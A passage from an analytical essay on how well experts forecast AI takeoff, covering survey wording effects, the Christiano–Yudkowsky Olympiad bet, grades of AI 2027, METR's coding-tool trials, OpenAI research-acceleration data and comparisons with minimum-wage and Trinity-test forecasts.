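The 23 percent figure is an estimate of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid-progress scenario at the end of 2030. The institute first reported it as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but corrected its wording after readers of the launch post pointed out the difference.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 15 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.15 × 90 + 0.85 × 10, or 22 percent, of the panel to choose "rapid", which is well above her own probability. Experts with very different beliefs can also give the same answer. Someone who is sure the panel will split evenly would say 50 percent, and so would someone who gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance and expects the whole panel to judge correctly whether it happened.

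At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to answering as if the question asked for a probability. Others probably did too, so there is no reliable way to convert the 23 percent into a chance of rapid progress.

The institute chose the odd wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote by the panel gives it something to score the forecasts against. It could have kept that question and also asked each expert for their own probability.

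The lowest option is also "slow", so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose it. One critic of the survey put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, while some panellists thought AI had already reached it in 2025. The critic and these panellists either understood the description very differently or disagreed about what existing AI could do. In both cases, a vote for "slow" could mean almost no progress or quite a lot.

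### Later rounds

Experts disagreed widely on LEAP's more specific questions. For example, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected 10 percent or less.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so readers can tell changes in opinion from changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026 that repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at level 8 and farming at level 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the averages rose only slightly, 15 percent of participants raised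 their answers by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one.

Experts in the same round forecast when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that beats a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent or more of the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

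The date of 2050 sounds like an even chance of AGI by then, but it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

Some forecasters outside the panel expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The milestone is narrower than LEAP's AGI because it doesn't require AI to do the work of lawyers or accountants. But definitions alone can't explain the gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts, unless one expects AI that can do all AI research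 to take decades to master other desk jobs.

Lifland and colleagues had also recently moved their forecasts to earlier dates, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. LEAP's members answered in the spring, before METR's estimate, and may have since changed their forecasts too.

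### Economists' forecasts of growth and jobs

Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, asked what AI would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the chances of several scenarios, then forecast growth and employment both overall and if a given scenario came true.

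The economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. This time the figures were probabilities, but of what a panel of experts would decide, so the 14 percent can't be compared directly with LEAP's 23 percent and doesn't show that economists are more sceptical than other experts.

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP).

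| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between the overall and rapid ones. Because an extra percentage point of growth adds up over time, the economists' rapid scenario would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

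The economists expected a greater change in work. About 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one in 2025. Overall, the economists forecast that this share would fall to 58 percent by 2050, well below the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2 percent. They expected it to fall to 55 percent if AI progress was rapid, and attributed about half of that decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

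None of these medians is close to even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, which needs growth of about 19 percent a year. At the economists' 3.5 percent, the American economy would take 20 years to double. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists see only a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s, and at 7 percent the economy would still take about ten years to double.

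A later LEAP round gave somewhat higher figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, the median expert expected 5 percent growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent.

The economists expected so little from such capable AI because electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, an ageing population will hold growth back, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Many also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are reasonable grounds for doubting an economic boom in the 2020s, but they are less convincing for the 2040s in a world where AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical work in 2030, because history offers no example of such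 a world. They are also weak evidence about how fast AI itself would improve, since Cunningham and colleagues showed that software could improve rapidly while economic growth hardly changed.

### AI ability or economic effect

Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3 percent of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1 percent. Most of the rest presumably reflects each forecaster's own uncertainty.

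The first figure is tiny partly because the forecasters expected similar growth in each scenario. Suppose two economists both predict growth of 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress and 2.5 percent without it. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 50 percent. Despite this serious disagreement about AI, their overall forecasts are 2.6 and 3.0 percent, only 0.4 points apart. If both instead gave rapid progress a 50 percent chance, but one expected it to bring growth of 10 percent and the other still expected 3.5 percent, their forecasts would be 3.25 points apart.

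The split also depends on respondents reading the scenarios the same way, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not have. If one economist takes "rapid" to mean an excellent assistant and another takes it to mean a replacement for most workers, their different growth forecasts count as a disagreement about economics, even though they disagree about AI.

This matters most for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios stop at 2030. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) is by a superforecaster who took part and who expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. The superforecaster therefore saw little difference between the two scenarios by 2050. Other participants may have assumed that AI would more or less stop improving in 2030. The study's conclusion that experts disagree mainly about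 economic effects is therefore fairly well supported for 2030 but much less so for 2050.

In a LEAP survey, Bayesian Investor gave a median forecast of 32 percent annual economic growth for 2030 to 2050, enough to double the economy every two and a half years. Several AI specialists in the study also forecast growth well above 10 percent. These forecasts are the closest to a takeoff, but the group medians don't show them.

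Experts who took part may differ from those who didn't. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and 147 finished, about 3 percent, perhaps because the survey took eight hours on average. Only 30 of those who finished worked in the AI industry, and Bayesian Investor suspects that the AI company employees who expect the biggest changes were too busy to join. The researchers gave extra weight to economists from under-represented regions and levels of experience, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct the results for differences in opinion about AI if those differences affected who replied.

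### The AI Impacts surveys

The older and larger surveys by AI Impacts, sent to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, had better response rates. The rate was 21 percent in 2016 (352 replies), 17 percent in 2022 (738 replies) and 15 percent in 2023 (2,778 replies).

AI Impacts asked about takeoff more directly than LEAP's scenarios do. In 2022, it told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how soon afterwards machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Most of that probability is on a slow or moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

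Respondents in all three surveys also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. About half thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. But when AI Impacts simply asked for the chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of AI surpassing people at every task, the median was 20 percent. These answers don't contradict each other, because the questions have different time limits and starting points, but people may also find a fast takeoff more likely after reading an argument for it.

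AI Impacts measured another effect of wording by asking randomly chosen respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asking others the same question about every *occupation*. In 2023, the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. People, including Karger and colleagues, usually quote the figure for tasks.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the answer by 69 years, perhaps because "task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges. By comparison, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and people took that as a striking change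 of opinion.

The effect can be even larger when probabilities are small. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. People with a settled belief about a probability would not change it 750,000-fold because of the format, so many respondents probably had no number in mind until someone asked.

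### Whether agreement is evidence of knowledge

Economists appear to agree more about economic growth as AI advances than about the minimum wage. In the table above, every group's overall growth forecast for the years to 2029 is 2.4 or 2.5 percent, whereas the Chicago panel of economists split almost evenly on whether a $9 minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find. The comparison is rough because group medians don't show how much individuals differ. Closer agreement also probably doesn't mean that economists know more about AI than about the minimum wage, which they have studied for decades.

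More likely, the AI forecasters started from the same number. The survey gave them all the same historical data, and recent US growth was 2.4 percent. Economists who study the minimum wage have many conflicting estimates to choose from and reasons to trust some more than others, so more evidence can produce more visible disagreement. The AI forecasters' answers spread out when they had to imagine rapid progress, where the historical data helped less.

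Different professions also gave similar answers. LEAP compared its four groups of experts on questions about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. But computer scientists and economists follow much of the same news and see the same test results, so they can easily share a mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their forecasts independently. The economists who forecast the return of lost wallets also mostly agreed with one another, and they were wrong about the effect of money.

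Disagreement among experts is more informative than agreement in one respect, because it guarantees that some of them are wrong. If half of a panel expects AGI before 2040 and half expects it after 2080, at least half will miss by decades, whenever it arrives. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the experts are right. It is good evidence only if they have been right about similar questions, and nobody has a record of predicting AI takeoffs.

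Experts do have track records on the AI progress leading up to a takeoff, and so far these are mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress most and AI experts somewhat less. LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Their median forecast for the end of 2030 was a score of 33 percent, and an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

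## Takeoff-related forecasts that can already be checked

Many forecasts of AI progress have already resolved, including Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet about AI and mathematics, which resolved in July 2025. These forecasts concern the run-up to a takeoff rather than takeoff itself. AI companies and METR have also begun to publish measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own development, which are the closest thing takeoff forecasters have to direct evidence.

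### The Olympiad bet

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question that would resolve within a few years and to which their theories implied different answers, but they had trouble finding one. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with technology, such as the growth of machine translation, because he thought Yudkowsky's outlook led to bad predictions about everyday events. Yudkowsky answered that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight trend lines wherever they could, and that their accounts differed mainly in how they ended.

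Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the question of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In this contest, the world's best school students attempt six problems. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance. Christiano first said less than 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 percent after more thought. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

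Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but not by much. He had given the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is two-to-one evidence in his favour. Someone who had put 75 percent on Christiano's theory and 25 percent on Yudkowsky's should now put 60 percent on Christiano's and 40 percent on Yudkowsky's. Christiano's first figure, before he thought a little more, was 4 percent. With that figure, the same result would have put Yudkowsky's theory slightly ahead, so the revision shifts the comparison as much as the result does. If no AI had reached gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84.

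Christiano had said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50. Doubling the odds raises 30 percent to 46, so his planned update was about as large as the arithmetic allows. Even that may be too much, because Olympiad problems have little to do with how a takeoff would go. His Olympiad forecast came from a guess about how far automated theorem-proving lagged behind other AI research, and he said it was hard to derive from a trend line. He could be wrong about theorem-proving and still be right that AI's effects on the economy will build up over years. More bets would have helped. Christiano calculated that if he gave each of eight events a 4 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12 percent, the odds would double in his favor if none of them happened.

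### Forecasters who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the Olympiad in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. When the institute scored the AI questions in 2025, it found that specialists had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI systems doing as well as they did by mid-2025.

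| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7 percent for the superforecasters and 24.6 percent for the specialists. The rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But the tournament's participants had some warning. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score in mid-2022. Those forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the actual score was 50 percent. That result came out during the tournament, and participants who saw it could have raised their forecasts.

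A simple trend did better. In early 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds that four leading models released in 2025 were one to three months ahead of that trend, so the trend was also slightly too low.

### Grading AI 2027

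The best-known forecast that erred in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and far surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later.

Early in 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, they had expected coding agents to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. *The November Revolution* gives GPT-5's score in August as 74.9 percent, and the best scores approached 80 percent only in November. At 65 percent of the scenario's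 pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

By autumn 2026, the pace forecast in *AI 2027* looked more plausible. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sets out the details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose, because METR looked at scores on tests of ability and the scenario's figures describe the pace of algorithmic research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so his top figure only just reaches the bottom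 of METR's range.

Naam looked at task length in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and reached the opposite verdict. In the scenario, AI can by now complete software tasks that would take a person months. Naam cites data on real in-house work, where agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On that basis, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long.

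This grade is too harsh. The scenario's forecasts were for task lengths on METR's scale, which uses tidy, self-contained programming tasks, and Naam acknowledges that its forecasters expected real work to be harder. Estimates based on AI's actual test scores are also 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure, so much of the gap lies between tests and real work. METR's *Notes*, a list of short research updates, helps explain this by reporting that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks. But a discrepancy of at least threefold remains after allowing for the change of scale, and to that extent the scenario does seem to have predicted faster progress than has occurred.

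### METR's trial of coding tools

None of these forecasts is about how much AI helps people do their jobs, which is closer to the input that takeoff models need. METR tested this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Everyone did tasks of both kinds, so differences in skill between programmers could not bias the comparison. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with the Claude models of the time.

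Before the results were known, METR collected forecasts from economists, AI researchers and the programmers themselves.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| AI researchers' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

All three groups got the direction wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent slower, which includes a small slowdown but excludes a speed-up of the size anyone forecast. Even after doing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time. They knew how long each task had taken with AI or without it, but never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Experience alone could not correct them without that comparison, which is also missing after a minimum-wage rise.

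METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Among the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part at all. METR (2026) now says that accurate experiments on this question are very difficult to run.

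The first trial's results are out of date for today's AI tools, but it is still a fair test of the forecasters, who were predicting the effect of the tools that existed then. The economists' 39 percent may be about right for some programmers today, which would mean they predicted roughly the right effect too early.

Indirect estimates of AI's contribution to research vary widely. Anthropic reported that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. In a test the same month, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best agents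 made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, while people spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1 percent improvement. Few easy improvements remained, because volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI set a goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026, and declared the goal met in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). This counts for little as a resolved forecast, because the company defined "research intern", did the work and judged the result.

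OpenAI's later figures, published in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, are more useful. They cover tasks that its researchers had handed to coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
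| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Assuming that success falls as tasks get longer, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October. Both findings can be true, because a company can become much better at getting useful results from agents on hard tasks before it can trust them with easy ones.

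The rise may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, as OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and programming, and agents always complete 80 percent of the monitoring tasks and 20 percent of the programming tasks. If monitoring grows from 5 to 43 percent of the delegated work, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely. The choice of tasks could also have made the rise smaller, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant who has been doing well.

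Success varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* also reports 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. This unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, the project would finish only twice as fast.

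People also still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, came out of conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

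### The fall in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower loss is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

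In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is roughly seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

Yet AI did not become more capable seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Figures from that post, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"), show how much this matters. The last column is Anthropic's version of the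 Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Models were therefore improving rapidly by other means while the loss was nearly flat, so the loss exaggerates how much progress sped up in 2026. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own capability index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for the field on Epoch AI's index. The two indices use different tests, but neither shows anything close to a sevenfold acceleration.

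The speed-up in loss may also be partly a one-time event. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that it coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming together at once. By this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated ideas and computing power in quick succession. If so, averaging over the whole period makes more sense. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a loss of 0.76 in the second half of 2026, which is twice the rate of the slow period but far less than seven times. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

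The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI's later models also divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph hides some early progress and makes the later fall look steeper by comparison.

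### Which theories of takeoff the data favour

Most of this evidence fits Christiano's gradual view better than a sudden jump. AI began to speed up AI research noticeably while people still came up with most of the ideas and agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours. No single group has been alone in the lead. Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its own model on OpenAI's code, which Mowshowitz reports is close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

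Yudkowsky can cite mathematics as evidence for his view. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. A modest-looking change in loss came with a dramatic change in what AI could do, which is the kind of surprise he had warned about. The change looks so dramatic partly because a model that gets most of the way to a proof scores nothing. But AI's effects on the world may depend on similar thresholds.

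The data are harder to interpret on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to work done by AI, but OpenAI attributes only a minor part of its gains in pretraining to automation. The two companies may really differ, but they are also measuring different things. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long, so an acceleration that depends on it would fade regardless of what AI contributes.

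Even if AI has caused all of the acceleration, a runaway takeoff and a brief burst look much alike in their early stages. Suppose AI has just cut the time software efficiency takes to double from six months to three, and that from then on it does all the research on fixed hardware. The first doubling then takes three months either way. If r, the returns to software research, is 1.2, the next two take 2.7 and 2.4 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.8, they take 3.6 and 4.2 months, and progress slows. After two doublings, the paths are still less than a month apart. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, from 1.3-fold to threefold, would correspond to doubling times from two months to more than four and a half, which is too imprecise to show which path the company was on.

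Better evidence on where past gains in AI came from would help forecasters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true at the scale of the leading companies, forecasters need to know how quickly AI can improve datasets as well as invent algorithms.

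Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish their measurements of algorithmic progress. Improvements like the transformer, which help most in very large training runs, can inflate estimates of r, and the size of this distortion depends on how a company measures progress. If it tests five years of improvements together at today's scale, it also counts gains that depended on growth in its computing power. The distortion is small if it compares methods every few months, because its computing power hardly changes in between. Davidson guesses that companies make these more frequent comparisons, but only they can confirm it.

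## What minimum-wage forecasts imply about takeoff forecasts

The argument from the minimum wage is probably right that exact numbers are harder to forecast for takeoff. But most of the error in a minimum-wage forecast remains even when forecasters have many past cases to draw on, and experts can sometimes answer useful questions about an event that has never happened.

### What past cases leave uncertain

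Suppose the true own-wage elasticity varies from one minimum-wage rise to the next, with an SD of 0.30, because labour markets differ. Economists have measured 27 rises, as many as Dube did, but without any error, and found an average of −0.02. They can still be wrong about the next rise, because the average of 27 cases may differ from the true average and because the next case will differ from the average anyway. Adding the two variances gives:

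variance of the forecast error = 0.30² + 0.30² ÷ 27 = 0.0933

The SD of the error is the square root of this, about 0.306.

| Past rises, measured perfectly | SD of the error in forecasting the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 |
| 5 | 0.329 |
| 27 | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 |

The first few cases improve a forecast, but going from 27 to 1,000 hardly improves it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from real variation between places. If the elasticities follow a bell curve, the next one has only about a 53 percent chance of being negative. An economist could know all 27 results perfectly and still give an answer like Wilkinson's when asked whether the next rise would reduce employment.

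The same economist would know a lot about the size of the effect. In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, Dube calls an elasticity of about −1 a "big negative", because job losses would cancel the whole gain in pay. In this example, the chance of an elasticity that negative is less than 1 in 1,000. If a law raises low-paid workers' average pay by 10 percent, the 90 percent range for the effect on their jobs is from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of about 5 percent.

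The SD of 0.30 is an assumption, and local knowledge might reduce it. The SD would fall to 0.21 if facts about each place explained half the variance, but only to 0.285 if they explained a tenth. Research on development programmes gives some support to both possibilities. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that accounting for study characteristics can appreciably reduce the variation in results, but in her later analysis the best single characteristic typically explained only about a tenth of that variation.

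A forum post with the same title quotes an early draft of Vivalt's paper, in which a significant positive result had only a 32 percent chance of being followed by another. The next result had a 61 percent chance of being statistically insignificant and a 7 percent chance of being significantly negative. Some of those insignificant results probably came from studies too small to detect a real effect. The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalising from such studies is much less of a problem than Vivalt does, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*

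### Coarse questions about takeoff

Suppose an expert forecasts the time between two milestones, such as the first AI that can do all AI research and the first that far surpasses people at everything. The expert's median is 2 years, with an SD of 0.7 in base-10 logarithms. Logarithms suit a quantity that could be weeks or decades because, on a log scale, a forecast ten times too long and one ten times too short are equally large errors. The 90 percent range extends 1.645 SDs, or a factor of about 14, either side of the median, from seven weeks to 28 years. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

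A minimum-wage forecast this vague would be useless, but a takeoff forecast this vague may still help a government decide whether it can take ten years to draft AI laws. The expert gives an 84 percent chance that the interval will be shorter than ten years, because ten years is five times the median, or about one standard deviation (0.7 in base-10 logarithms) above it.

These probabilities depend on the expert's SD. If the expert is overconfident and the SD should be 1.4, they change a great deal.

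| Length of the interval | SD of 0.7 | SD of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 10% | 26% |
| Three months to ten years | 74% | 43% |
| Over ten years | 16% | 31% |

In the minimum-wage example, economists could see from the 27 past rises how much elasticities vary. The takeoff expert has only personal judgement, and both specialists and superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. So a coarse takeoff forecast can be useful only if its stated uncertainty is about right, and the commenter would doubt that it is.

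### The bets on the first nuclear test

Forecasters can sometimes rely on a good theory when they have no past cases. Scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory set off the first nuclear explosion on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. They had no earlier explosions to study, so they based their predictions on nuclear physics.

Some of them bet on how powerful the explosion would be, measured in tons of TNT. Estimates of the true yield have risen since. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18,000 tons, the US government's official figure is 21,000, and *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) gives 24,800, plus or minus 2,000. The table compares several of the bets with the newest figure.

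| Scientist | Bet, in tons | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey | 0 | Predicted a dud |
| Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director | 200 or 300 | Too low by a factor of 124 or 83 |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of explosives | About 1,000 | Too low by a factor of 25 |
| Hans Bethe, head of theory | 8,000 | Too low by a factor of 3.1 |
| Isidor Rabi, a consultant | 18,000 | Too low by a factor of 1.4 |
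| Edward Teller | About 45,000 | Too high by a factor of 1.8 |

Rabi won, but he had chosen 18,000 only because others had taken all the low numbers, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Someone whose forecast of takeoff speed proves right may have been just as lucky.

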